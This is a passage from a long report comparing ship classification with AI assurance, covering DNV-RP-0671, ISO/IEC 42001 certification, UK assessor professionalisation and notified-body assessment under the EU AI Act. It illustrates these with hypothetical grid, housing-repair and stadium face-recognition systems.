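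DNV wants such checks to run as part of the release process. In this example, the company's software could block the installation of a new forecasting model until the model had passed the tests and the assurance case included the results.

A change that crosses the boundaries between modules is harder to detect. Drivers who keep finding their cars half charged might start to override the schedule and charge at six in the evening. The assumption that chargers follow the schedule would then be false, even though neither the model nor the program had changed. DNV lists avoiding "costly re-certification" among the benefits of reassessing only the affected modules. How much a company can safely save depends on whether the assessors have identified all the important connections. After a major retraining, the network company would be wise to also repeat some tests of the whole tool.

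### The companion documents

DNV released the AI practice in October 2023 in a set of nine new or updated documents on data, sensors, algorithms and digital twins. The other documents give more detailed guidance on the components and evidence that an assurance case relies on.

In the grid example, the practice on data quality management would apply to the meter readings, and the practice on machine learning would apply to the forecasting model. The machine learning practice contains assurance activities and requirements for keeping an application within acceptable risk, according to DNV's *Taking AI from hype to real value*. If the company had a digital twin of its network, a computer model kept up to date with live measurements, it could use the practice on digital twins. The October 2023 edition of that practice covers the quality of the twin and the organisation that maintains it (DNV,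 2023).

Much of the evidence for the top claim comes from a simulated town, so DNV's practice *Assurance of simulation models* (2021) matters a great deal here. It starts from the risk of the application, which determines how much confidence the user needs in the model. The assessors compare the supplier's maturity with the level of confidence needed, then check the model itself, including whether it matches reality. If the simulated drivers always obeyed the schedule, thousands of successful runs would not show what happens when real drivers override it.

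### The five-year certificate

When it released the documents, DNV warned that its usual certificates would not suit AI. DNV (2023) explained that mechanical and electrical systems degrade over years, whereas systems with AI "change within milliseconds". A usual DNV certificate, normally valid for three to five years, "could be invalidated with each collected data point". DNV proposed assuring these systems continuously, or at least as often as they change.

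Taken literally, the warning is exaggerated. Many AI models do not change between updates, however much data they process. The forecasting model in the example receives new meter readings every half-hour but does not change until the company retrains it. Only a system that learns while in use could change with each data point.

A new data point can also undermine a certificate when the model has not changed. If the temperature in the town falls to −14 °C but the evidence for the model covers only temperatures down to −10 °C, the guarantee no longer applies, and the company needs to know this quickly. Monitoring the assumptions is therefore as important as retesting the model, and a fixed expiry date ensures neither by itself.

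On its page for the recommended practice, DNV contrasts continuous validation with "rubber stamps" that are valid for, say, five years. DNV does not name ship certificates, and the description would be unfair to its own, because its ship business already combines fixed survey dates with extra checks after events such as damage.

For AI, DNV relies mainly on events and new information to trigger reassessment. This suits software that may change every week, but the company running the system usually learns of an event first and may have to decide whether it matters enough to act on. A fixed schedule is cruder but much easier for an outsider to check. The network company could use both, with new tests at every retraining and an outside assessment at least once a year.

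### Guidance without a certificate

DNV-RP-0671 is a recommended practice, not a law or part of DNV's class rules. DNV's *Navigate the complexities of digital transformation while upholding trustworthy and responsible standards* says that companies should use its digital practices "as guidelines and a framework". DNV developed them with the energy industry and put them through a global hearing before publication. Any organisation can use DNV-RP-0671, including an AI system's developer, so "assured under DNV-RP-0671" would not necessarily mean that anyone independent was involved.

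Hafver (2025), in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a presentation by a DNV researcher, explains that DNV-RP-0671 sets requirements for the assurance process, which then produces requirements for the AI. These requirements bind only those who choose to follow them or agree to do so in a contract. DNV's *Quality assurance of Digital Twins* says that DNV's earlier practice on digital twins offers suppliers and users "a contractual reference". The network company could likewise require its software supplier to follow DNV-RP-0671.

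DNV is less consistent about how its method relates to the law. Writing as a DNV vice president in *How to trust systems with AI inside*, Pedersen said that the method was not tied to any jurisdiction, but that one aim was to help companies demonstrate conformity with the EU AI Act. DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, a promotional page, calls the practice "invaluable in proving compliance with any laws or regulations". Yet the practice itself offers no legal advice to ensure compliance, according to the summary in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*. A well-made assurance case could give a regulator useful evidence, but following DNV's method does not in itself show that a system is legal.

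DNV does not appear to issue any certificate under DNV-RP-0671. Its closest product is a review of companies that develop AI. According to DNV's *AI vendor capability assessment*, the assessors conduct interviews, read documents and score the company from 1 ("initial") to 5 ("optimized"). The company receives a statement of capability and a digital mark for use in its marketing. DNV also issues certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. Both services assess the organisation, but a customer who saw DNV's mark on a grid software company's website might well assume that DNV had tested the software.

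Customers should also check whether they are entitled to rely on DNV's work. Under a notice in the report for the Norwegian regulator, third parties may not rely on the contents and DNV owes them no duty of care, unless DNV agrees otherwise in writing. That report was general advice and did not assess any particular system. But if DNV used similar terms when it assessed the charging tool, the town's residents would be in much the same position as the cargo owners of the Nicholas H, whose claim against the classification society failed.

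### How well the method works

The published trials of the method come mainly from DNV and its partners. The ferry study had authors from DNV, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Zeabuz, which develops autonomous ferry technology. It shows that specialists can use contracts to describe a complicated system, but not that the method finds more faults than ordinary testing would. The abandoned attempt at a single large case is a credible reason for using modules.

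Researchers could test whether DNV's method helps teams find faults by planting faults in several copies of a system and giving them to different teams, only some of which used the method. They could then compare how many faults each team found and how long it took. No independent study of this kind appears to exist for DNV-RP-0671, and there are no public figures on how often systems assured under it fail. Hafver's DNV presentation lists limited experience and knowledge among the challenges of assuring AI.

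DNV mentions one form of outside recognition, the inclusion of its practice in the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The portfolio states that inclusion is not a government endorsement of a technique or an organisation, so the listing is no evidence that the method works.

DNV has a commercial reason to present AI assurance as both necessary and achievable. On its promotional page for the practice, under the heading "Market potential", DNV predicts that better tools will create opportunities for assurance services. Its investment arm also buys stakes in start-ups that work on trust in AI. DNV's announcement *Shaping the future of AI assurance* asserts that 95% of industrial AI pilots fail because nobody can trust them to scale safely. It gives no source for the figure, and pilots also fail for other reasons, such as high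 costs or a lack of useful results.

DNV makes similar claims about electricity networks. OGN's *Digital trust will 'unlock' millions in stranded energy innovation capital* reports DNV's view that a lack of digital trust has stranded hundreds of millions of pounds of investment in AI pilots. DNV also wants energy regulators to become "continuous assurance orchestrators". If regulators agreed, demand for DNV's services would probably grow, and continuous assurance could bring in recurring fees. This doesn't weaken the technical case for retesting a retrained model, but DNV's estimates of how much assurance is needed deserve some scepticism.

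The vendor assessment may also involve a conflict of interest. DNV sets target levels for a company's capabilities, scores the company against them and recommends how to close any gaps. If the company follows the advice and returns for a new score, DNV will partly be judging its own recommendations.

### Compared with risk-based approval

An assurance case for the charging tool would have much in common with the risk-based approval of the hydrogen-powered bulk carrier described earlier. For example, the substation relay does a similar job to the gas detectors that shut off the ship's hydrogen supply.

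The ship's designers, though, had an oil-fuelled engine room as a benchmark. Some AI systems also have an obvious benchmark. Glomsrud and colleagues want an autonomous vessel to be at least as safe as one under human control, and the network company could compare its tool with a fixed charging timetable. For a task nobody has done before, the parties must choose a threshold themselves. The method can show that the charging tool meets its 99.9% target, but a more cautious company might have insisted on 99.99%.

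The hydrogen system was also an exception on a ship that otherwise followed class rules. Similarly, most companies in Norway's offshore industry follow the standards that the regulator lists, because otherwise they must show that their own approach is at least as good. In December 2024 Markussen and colleagues found that no standards or guidelines existed specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry. They recommended that companies write joint guidelines, partly to reduce each company's burden of proof. DNV's staff thus saw a need for shared requirements in addition to case-by-case arguments.

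McGeorge and Glomsrud argue reasonably against fixing some of those requirements too early. Many industries use past experience to prescribe how rigorously a system must be assured. McGeorge and Glomsrud think AI changes too fast for that experience to remain valid, and prefer to judge directly whether the evidence for each system is strong and objective. But this leaves more to the assessor's judgement. They accept that different teams could build different assurance cases for the same system, and that all of them could be acceptable. A customer would then find it hard to tell a legitimate difference of opinion from a lenient assessment.

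Their own history of steamboats suggests that rules should come eventually. Between 1816 and 1848, 233 boiler explosions on steamboats killed 2,562 people. Laws that made owners and captains responsible did not help much, because neither group knew how to prevent the explosions. Accidents fell sharply once engineers understood the causes and governments enforced standards for building and operating boilers, almost a century after the first explosion. Case-by-case assurance is probably the best available method while the causes of AI failures are still unclear. It could also produce the experience needed to write rules, as early hydrogen projects can for ships, but only if companies share what they learn. On the ferry project, the parties were reluctant to share all their details even with each other.

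DNV-RP-0671 also creates no public register. An underwriter can look up a ship's class, but a town council would have to ask the network company whether anyone had assessed the charging tool. The company could decline to show the assurance case or show only a favourable summary. If one assessor had rejected the tool and a second had accepted it, the council might never find out.

Ship classification and DNV's method for AI differ most when somebody neglects the work. A shipowner who misses an annual survey loses class. If the network company installs a retrained model without testing it, the assurance case is out of date under DNV's method, but the tool keeps running and nobody outside the company has to be told. The company could give its insurer or the energy regulator a contractual right to see each update to the assurance case and to stop the tool if one is missing. Otherwise, the first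 sign of trouble may be the relay disconnecting every charger in town.

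## Certifying the organisation instead of the system: ISO/IEC 42001

The classification societies DNV and Bureau Veritas certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. BSI offers the same service. Auditors examine a company's procedures, records and staff. If these meet the standard, the company receives a management-system certificate, which is not direct evidence about any one product.

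### What the standard requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, formally titled *Information technology*, in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services that include AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide the necessary resources. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and choose measures to control them. It must also assess how each system's use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. It then uses internal audits and management reviews to check whether it is meeting these requirements.

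An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Mohandas, writing for the association Women in CyberSecurity. A company does not have to adopt them all, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or omitting each one.

The organisation makes many of the most important decisions itself. It decides which of its activities the management system covers and sets the criteria for acceptable risk. Its own managers then approve whatever risk remains. This flexibility lets a bank and a ten-person start-up use the same standard, but the standard contains no equivalent of the IACS rule that sets a minimum strength for a ship's hull.

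In March 2026 the European standards body CEN adopted the ISO text unchanged as a European standard. The adoption did not make certification compulsory, and the EU AI Act imposes its own quality-management duties.

### Three years of audits

Suppose a company called Larkfield, with 90 staff, sells software to housing associations. The software reads tenants' repair requests and moves urgent ones, such as reports of gas leaks, to the top of the list. Some customers have started asking for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so Larkfield hires a certifier.

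Certifiers of management systems follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an accreditation body, explains the audit process. In the first stage, the auditors read Larkfield's documents and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. In the second, they visit to find out whether staff follow the company's procedures and whether those procedures work. They interview developers, watch them at work and check a sample of records.

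The auditors find that Larkfield released a new version of its software in February without the impact assessment that its own procedure requires. They record a nonconformity, which must cite a specific requirement and the evidence that Larkfield failed to meet it. They are not allowed to suggest the cause or the solution. Larkfield works out that nothing in its release process checks for an assessment, and adds a step that blocks any release without one.

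Before granting a certificate, the certifier must confirm that the company has corrected every major nonconformity. For minor ones, the company only needs an acceptable plan to correct them. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the second-stage audit, it must repeat that stage. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

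If the certification body decides in Larkfield's favour on 10 May 2027, the first surveillance audit is due by 10 May 2028 and another follows in 2029. Larkfield needs a recertification audit before the certificate expires in May 2030. The timetable resembles a ship's annual and five-yearly surveys, but a ship changes much less between surveys than Larkfield's software might between audits.

### Who checks the certifier

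Larkfield's certifier is itself accredited. PAB's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), from the Philippine accreditation bureau, shows what accreditation involves. A certifier describes how it meets each clause, and the bureau records its findings and marks some points to check on site. For example, a competent evaluator must have watched each new auditor conduct an audit. The certifier also needs insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities.

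Some of the strictest rules concern consultancy. A certifier may not offer to design or set up management systems, or carry out internal audits for the companies it certifies. An employee who has advised a company must wait two years after the advice ends before helping to audit that company. Otherwise the person who wrote Larkfield's risk procedure could later have to assess it.

DNV accepts this restriction. Its *The 8 steps to certification* tells customers that DNV "cannot help you implement your management system". However, DNV sells training on the standard, and its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* suggests that companies consider a preliminary evaluation by their certifier, so that they can correct nonconformities before the official process starts. The rules also allow a certifier to explain its findings and clarify requirements, but an auditor who explains in enough detail why a procedure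 falls short has more or less told the company how to fix it. Even with the ban on consultancy, Larkfield chooses and pays its certifier, just as a shipowner does.

Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. According to *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), by the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, certification audits call for knowledge of AI, auditing, ethics, law and the client's industry, a combination one person is unlikely to have. An ICAEW official who sits on BSI's AI committee warned that people sometimes mistake ISO/IEC 42006 for a standard covering every kind of AI audit.

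Accreditation for this work is also new. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, was still developing it when the British government published a plan for AI assurance in September 2025. Customers should therefore check that a certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, not only older standards such as ISO 9001.

### What the certificate leaves open

Larkfield decided that its software may miss at most 5% of urgent requests. In a test on 400 urgent requests, the software missed 12, or 3%, so a manager approved the release. But it missed eight (20%) of the 40 requests from tenants who write little English, and only four of the other 360.

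The auditors can confirm that Larkfield ran the test, compared the result with its limit and obtained approval. A good auditor might also ask whether the impact assessment considered tenants with little English, because the standard requires companies to consider effects on groups. But the audit rules do not require anyone to run the software on new requests. A competitor could set its limit at 15% and hold the same certificate, unless the law or its customers required a stricter limit.

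Auditors can also miss failures because they check only a sample. If Larkfield released 40 versions in a year and skipped the impact assessment for four of them, auditors who checked five releases at random would have about a 57% chance of missing all four. The audit report must include a disclaimer that the audit relied on sampling. Auditors also consider whether the management system can ensure that the company meets its legal duties, but IAS notes that this is not a legal compliance audit.

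For *Going pro?* (2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance or related work. Many were sceptical of ISO/IEC 42001 because a company can often comply just by having a process, however superficial. One auditor said that for some criteria a company could do very little or an enormous amount.

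This is a little harsh, since second-stage auditors are supposed to judge whether the management system is effective. But they judge it largely against objectives the company chose. Larkfield's process effectively enforces its 5% limit, but that does little to help a tenant whose report of a gas leak is among the 20%.

The interviews are evidence of what practitioners think, but they don't measure how often AI fails at certified companies. Measuring that would require comparing failures at certified companies with failures at similar uncertified ones. Even if certified companies had a lower failure rate, the certificate might not be the cause, because companies that already manage AI well can get it most easily. For the same reason, a well-known AI developer's certificate is weak evidence that its models are safe. A customer should at least ask which of the developer's activities the certificate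 covers.

### Testing the system itself

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is much closer to the audit of a shipping company's safety management than to a class survey of a ship. A few other schemes test AI systems directly. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, worked with the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and Johannes Kepler University Linz to develop one called Trusted AI. According to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from their joint venture, the assessors check whether a system can be shown to have the quality and trustworthiness needed for a defined use. They look at technical performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development and data protection. TÜV Austria then issues the certificate.

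For Larkfield, a direct test could mean running the software on thousands of requests its developers had never seen and reporting the results separately for different groups of tenants. The table compares such a test with the management-system certificate.

| A housing association's question | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Direct test of one version |
|---|---|---|
| Does Larkfield assess risks before each release? | Yes, as far as the auditors' sample shows | Not necessarily covered |
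| How many urgent requests does the software miss? | Not covered | Measured on the test requests |
| Who decides how many misses are acceptable? | Larkfield | Depends on the scheme |
| What happens after Larkfield retrains the model? | Staff should follow the procedure, and a later audit may check | The result applies only to the old version until someone repeats the test |

Neither certificate is a good substitute for the other. The housing association would want a test of the version it is buying, and some assurance that Larkfield will test the next one properly. This is compatible with DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance*, which places management systems near the base of a "pyramid of assurance" as a foundation for trustworthy AI. DNV's sales page says that certification demonstrates a company's "commitment" to safe and ethical AI. That wording stops short of saying the AI is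 safe, but a hurried buyer may miss the difference. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale.

Direct testing has its own problems. A scheme built around a defined use suits Larkfield's software better than a general-purpose chatbot. The press release for Trusted AI mentions numerous projects but gives no figures on how the certified systems performed afterwards. Trusted AI also offers gap analyses as part of the process that leads to certification, which raises much the same question of independence as DNV's preliminary evaluations.

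### Who is competent to assess AI

Both kinds of certificate depend on competent assessors, whom customers find hard to recognise. The UK technology ministry's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) counts 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, employing an estimated 12,500 people. The ministry found the quality of their services unclear. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

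DSIT considered three ways the government could raise quality: supporting professional certification or registration for individual assessors, encouraging certification of particular methods, such as a bias audit, and encouraging accreditation of whole assurance firms. It left the certification of AI products out of scope.

DSIT preferred to start by certifying individuals. Certifying methods could be slow and expensive, and might suggest that experts agree on best practice when they do not. DSIT pointed to a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where certification takes six months to a year on average. It thought accrediting firms looked more promising for later, once accreditors had more standards to use. It also thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately.

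*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the CDEI, a British government unit, gives some support for this caution. It drew on interviews with experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, and found that certification was consistently one of the last parts of the governance system to mature.

Tech Monitor compared the roadmap's aims with the early Lloyd's Register, whose list of ships gave merchants and insurers confidence. However, flag states now authorise classification societies rather than individual surveyors, and the societies are responsible for their surveyors' competence. The difference matters because a professional qualification does not remove the pressure an assessor can face from an employer that wants to keep a client, although a code of ethics might help the assessor refuse an improper request.

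It is also unclear what the qualification should cover. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but not on how much of each or how to apply them. Many thought their own organisation was best placed to certify others. Experienced assessors may see no reason to get a certificate, so holding one could become a sign of inexperience. The study recommends separate tracks for different specialisms, because assessing AI in finance requires different knowledge from assessing it in social media. That seems sensible, though customers would have to know which track to ask for.

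Research by the Alan Turing Institute for DSIT found that auditors must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. Assurance firms mostly train their auditors in-house, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

In June 2026 the government announced a consortium to develop the profession. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it, and its members include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In its first year the consortium is due to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for the information that assessors need from their clients. The information requirements may matter as much as the qualifications. DSIT found that assessors often struggle to get information from companies worried about commercial secrets, and even an excellent auditor can't find Larkfield's 20% miss rate without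 the test data.

techUK, a technology trade association, reported in *One year on* (2026) that by September 2026 the work was under way, but the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. Professional certification is expected to start with AI auditing. The National Physical Laboratory leads a new Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to make assessors' results easier to compare. DSIT had promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026, but in September techUK still described the fund as about to open.

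## Third-party assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk AI systems, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary. The provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, is responsible for the assessment. Before selling the system in the EU, the provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In most cases the provider does this assessment itself.

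The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, also changed how outside assessors check AI in products such as medical devices.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

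An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and biometrics (the analysis of faces, voices and other physical features). Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk under these laws if it is a product they cover, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third party to assess that product.

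Many high-risk systems do not need outside assessment under the Act, although accounts of it often give the impression that they all do. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the relevant provision, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas must use a procedure called internal control, in which they check their own quality-management system and technical documentation. A company that sells software for screening job applicants therefore assesses itself.

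Biometric systems are the exception. Their provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission can adopt common specifications as a substitute.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
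| Hiring, education, critical infrastructure and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if these do not exist or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| The same, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | A public market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
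| AI in a product under the main list of safety laws in Annex I | Normally a notified body, unless the product law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards and recognised standards or specifications also cover all the AI requirements |
| AI in machinery, vehicles or aircraft | Whoever the law for that sector specifies |

Machinery has been in the last row only since 2026, when the Omnibus exempted it from most of the Act. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

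In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, four researchers from Germany's national accreditation body mapped the procedures for each type of product (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). They found that the Act has gaps that come from the product laws, which mostly classify products by the risks they posed before AI was added. If adding AI makes a simple product more dangerous, the product may still need no third-party assessment, and the AI in it is then not classed as high-risk. AI in most custom-made medical devices is excluded for the same reason, even when a wrong output could kill the patient.

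They also examined toys, some boats and other products whose makers can avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A literal reading of the Act would put AI in these products outside the high-risk category. The researchers argued against that reading because the Act has a special rule for makers of high-risk products who use this option, and that rule would otherwise have no purpose. The Omnibus supports their argument by confirming that a high-risk classification does not remove the option, so some high-risk AI in regulated products can go without assessment by a notified body.

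### What the notified body examines

Suppose a company called Tarnholm sells software that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification. (Data-protection law may restrict it too, but that is a separate matter.) If no harmonised standard or common specification is available, Tarnholm has to use a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure:

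1. Tarnholm applies to a notified body of its choice. It submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality-management system, and declares in writing that it has not made the same application elsewhere.
2. The notified body decides whether the quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, and gives reasons.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where its task requires, it gets full access to the data that Tarnholm used for training, validation and testing, if necessary through a remote connection.
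4. It can demand more evidence or more tests. If Tarnholm's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests of its own.
5. If every other reasonable means of checking has failed, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.
6. It issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions, or refuses and explains why. If the training data are at fault, Tarnholm has to retrain the model before applying again.

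The written declaration in the first step makes it harder to apply to several notified bodies at once and keep the most lenient answer, but it does not stop Tarnholm from choosing a lenient notified body to begin with.

A ship surveyor can measure the steel without first exhausting other methods, whereas a notified body can examine the model only as a last resort. This restriction probably matters little for Tarnholm's software, because the notified body can learn how often the software confuses two faces by running it on thousands of photographs. It would matter more if the assessors suspected a weakness that appears only in rare conditions, which test results alone may miss.

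After issuing the certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits, though Annex VII sets no interval for them. It may also visit the premises where Tarnholm develops and tests the software, and it can test the software again.

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to four years for Annex III systems such as Tarnholm's, and five years for AI in products. The notified body can extend a certificate only after a reassessment. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the notified body sets. This requirement to correct a fault by a deadline works much like a condition of class. The provider can appeal the notified body's decision.

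The Omnibus extended parts of this procedure to AI in products that a notified body assesses. Under the original Act, some of these assessments would have covered the AI and its documentation but not the manufacturer's quality-management system. Jacobs and colleagues considered this inadequate for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque, because an assessor learns little from a single inspection about how the company will handle later changes. They also warned that under the Commission's proposed amendment, an assessor could in some cases have checked the company without testing the AI. The final text requires assessment of both the quality-management system and the AI, and adds the periodic audits.

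If a notified body loses its designation, the national authority that supervises it must assess the effect on the certificates the body issued and report to the Commission and the other member states within three months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Tarnholm could therefore lose its certificate because of its assessor's failings.

### Retraining every quarter

Tarnholm receives its certificate on 1 March 2028 and retrains the software every three months, starting on 1 June. The certificate can last until 1 March 2032, and Tarnholm will have produced 15 new versions before then. Fully assessing each one would be expensive, and some assessments might not finish before the next version was ready.

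A system needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43 adds that, for systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Lawyers could argue over whether a model retrained in the office four times a year "continues to learn". The answer may not matter much, because the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment.

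So Tarnholm writes a plan before it applies. It will add new photographs from the same types of camera and leave the rest of the software unchanged. Each version must pass a fixed test, for which the figures here are invented. It must recognise at least 95% of banned supporters and wrongly stop at most one in 10,000 other visitors overall, and at most one in 5,000 in any age group.

| Retraining | What changes | What follows |
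|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | The new version recognises 96% and stays within both limits on false alarms | Tarnholm can release it without a new assessment |
| September 2028 | It recognises 97%, but wrongly stops one in 2,000 visitors over 60 | The version falls outside the plan, so Tarnholm should hold it back and fix it |
| December 2028 | Tarnholm switches to a different type of neural network, which passes all the tests | The plan did not cover this, so the notified body decides whether to reassess the system or add a supplement to the certificate |
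| March 2029 | Tarnholm adds a feature that flags visitors who look aggressive | The intended purpose has changed, so the system needs a new assessment |

Even the June version could lead to a dispute. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that "could affect" compliance, and the annex has no explicit exception for planned changes. Tarnholm could avoid this by agreeing at the start to send its test results every quarter.

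The exception is sensible, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how well the provider writes the plan. If the test used photographs of 400 banned supporters, a version with a true recognition rate of 94% would still pass nearly one time in four. With 4,000 supporters, the chance would fall below 1%. The plan should also set fixed limits. If Tarnholm's plan had allowed each version to be half a percentage point worse than the last, recognition could have fallen by 7.5 points over 15 versions, with every change still within the plan.

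A notified body can raise these objections before it issues the certificate. Under internal control, nobody outside the company reviews the plan in advance. The provider of a hiring system sets its own limits, tests each version against them and decides whether a change is substantial. It has an incentive to plan for as many changes as it can.

### Waiting for standards and assessors

The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the original date. Those for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because standards and the national authorities that supervise the system were late.

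A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes prEN 18286, a draft standard dated 30 October 2025 on quality management under the Act. Providers will gain the presumption from this standard only after the standards bodies have adopted the text and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, prEN 18286 follows the Act's list of quality-management duties.

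Another forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, covers the assessment itself. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, it sets out phases and checkpoints, and the type of evidence needed for each requirement. This could make notified bodies more consistent. Without it, Tarnholm might get a different answer depending on which body it chose.

Notified bodies need a designation for each type of AI they assess, and the Omnibus introduced a list of codes for these types. Tarnholm's assessor would need the code for remote biometric identification, and probably the one for machine learning on images and video. There are separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as AI agents. According to Jacobs and colleagues, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer assessors under Annex VII to meet ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products. A certifier that has only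 done ISO/IEC 42001 audits would therefore need additional competence.

Organisations that are already notified bodies for a product listed in the Act's main group, such as medical devices, may assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the Act. A national authority must already have checked them against certain requirements on independence and competence, and they must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. A classification society's certification business could use this arrangement if it already held such a product designation, but authorisation to survey ships would not qualify it.

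According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. The binding text requires only that organisations apply by the January deadline and does not specify what happens to those whose applications are still pending. Manufacturers who want a certificate in time for August 2028 would be wise to ask their notified body about this early.

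Older systems will be exempt for longer. If Tarnholm lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without a certificate until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Shipping has similar exemptions. After the loss of the MOL Comfort, for example, ClassNK applied its stricter rules only to new contracts. But an exempt ship eventually wears out, whereas Tarnholm could keep selling copies of an old model indefinitely. The exemption also gives providers a reason to describe every update as minor, or to put off improvements that would make the whole Act apply.

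### A certification catalogue in practice

Researchers have begun to try out the kind of assessment the Act calls for. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess an AI system as a certifier might. They chose the emotion-recognition software in RIOT, a 2018 art installation. A webcam records a viewer watching a film about a riot, and the story changes depending on whether the viewer seems angry, afraid, calm or surprised.

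The catalogue covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers first estimated how much harm a failure in each area could do. They rated four as medium risk and examined two of those, reliability and fairness, in detail. The system was reliable enough for its purpose, but it lacked complete documentation and tests under difficult conditions. The researchers thought it could pass on reliability after improvements. Nobody had defined which groups to compare for fairness or how to measure differences between them, and the researchers concluded that fairness could not be certified without significant further work.

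The catalogue was detailed enough to make an important issue hard to overlook, but it was slow to use, with some nearly identical questions and little guidance on how to answer them. Most of the questions concerned documentation, and none dealt directly with the program's code. The researchers noted that this could suit companies that want to keep their code secret, because documents alone might be enough for a certificate. However, a certifier who relies on documents may miss a fault that the provider has also missed. Annex VII deals with this better, since a notified body that doubts the provider's tests must run its own.

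The trial is limited evidence about commercial certification. RIOT's developers never meant to certify the system and had moved on to other work, although the lead developer answered some questions. The researchers had to guess which version of the model the installation used. In an ordinary assessment, a company could have supplied the missing documents and corrected some of the faults. But the model had only 15,640 adjustable parameters, and its code was public. Assessing two of the six areas was still laborious, so a large commercial system will probably take much longer.

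### Compared with ship classification

The Act and ship classification differ in who writes the rules, who examines the product and how often, and what happens when a product loses its certificate.

| | Ship classification | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The classification society writes them, subject to minimum requirements agreed through IACS | Lawmakers set the requirements, and standards bodies write the technical detail |
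| Examination | A surveyor from the society | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and some products |
| Frequency | Every year, with a major survey every five years | Under internal control, once and after each substantial modification; with a notified body, also periodic audits and a reassessment after four or five years at most |
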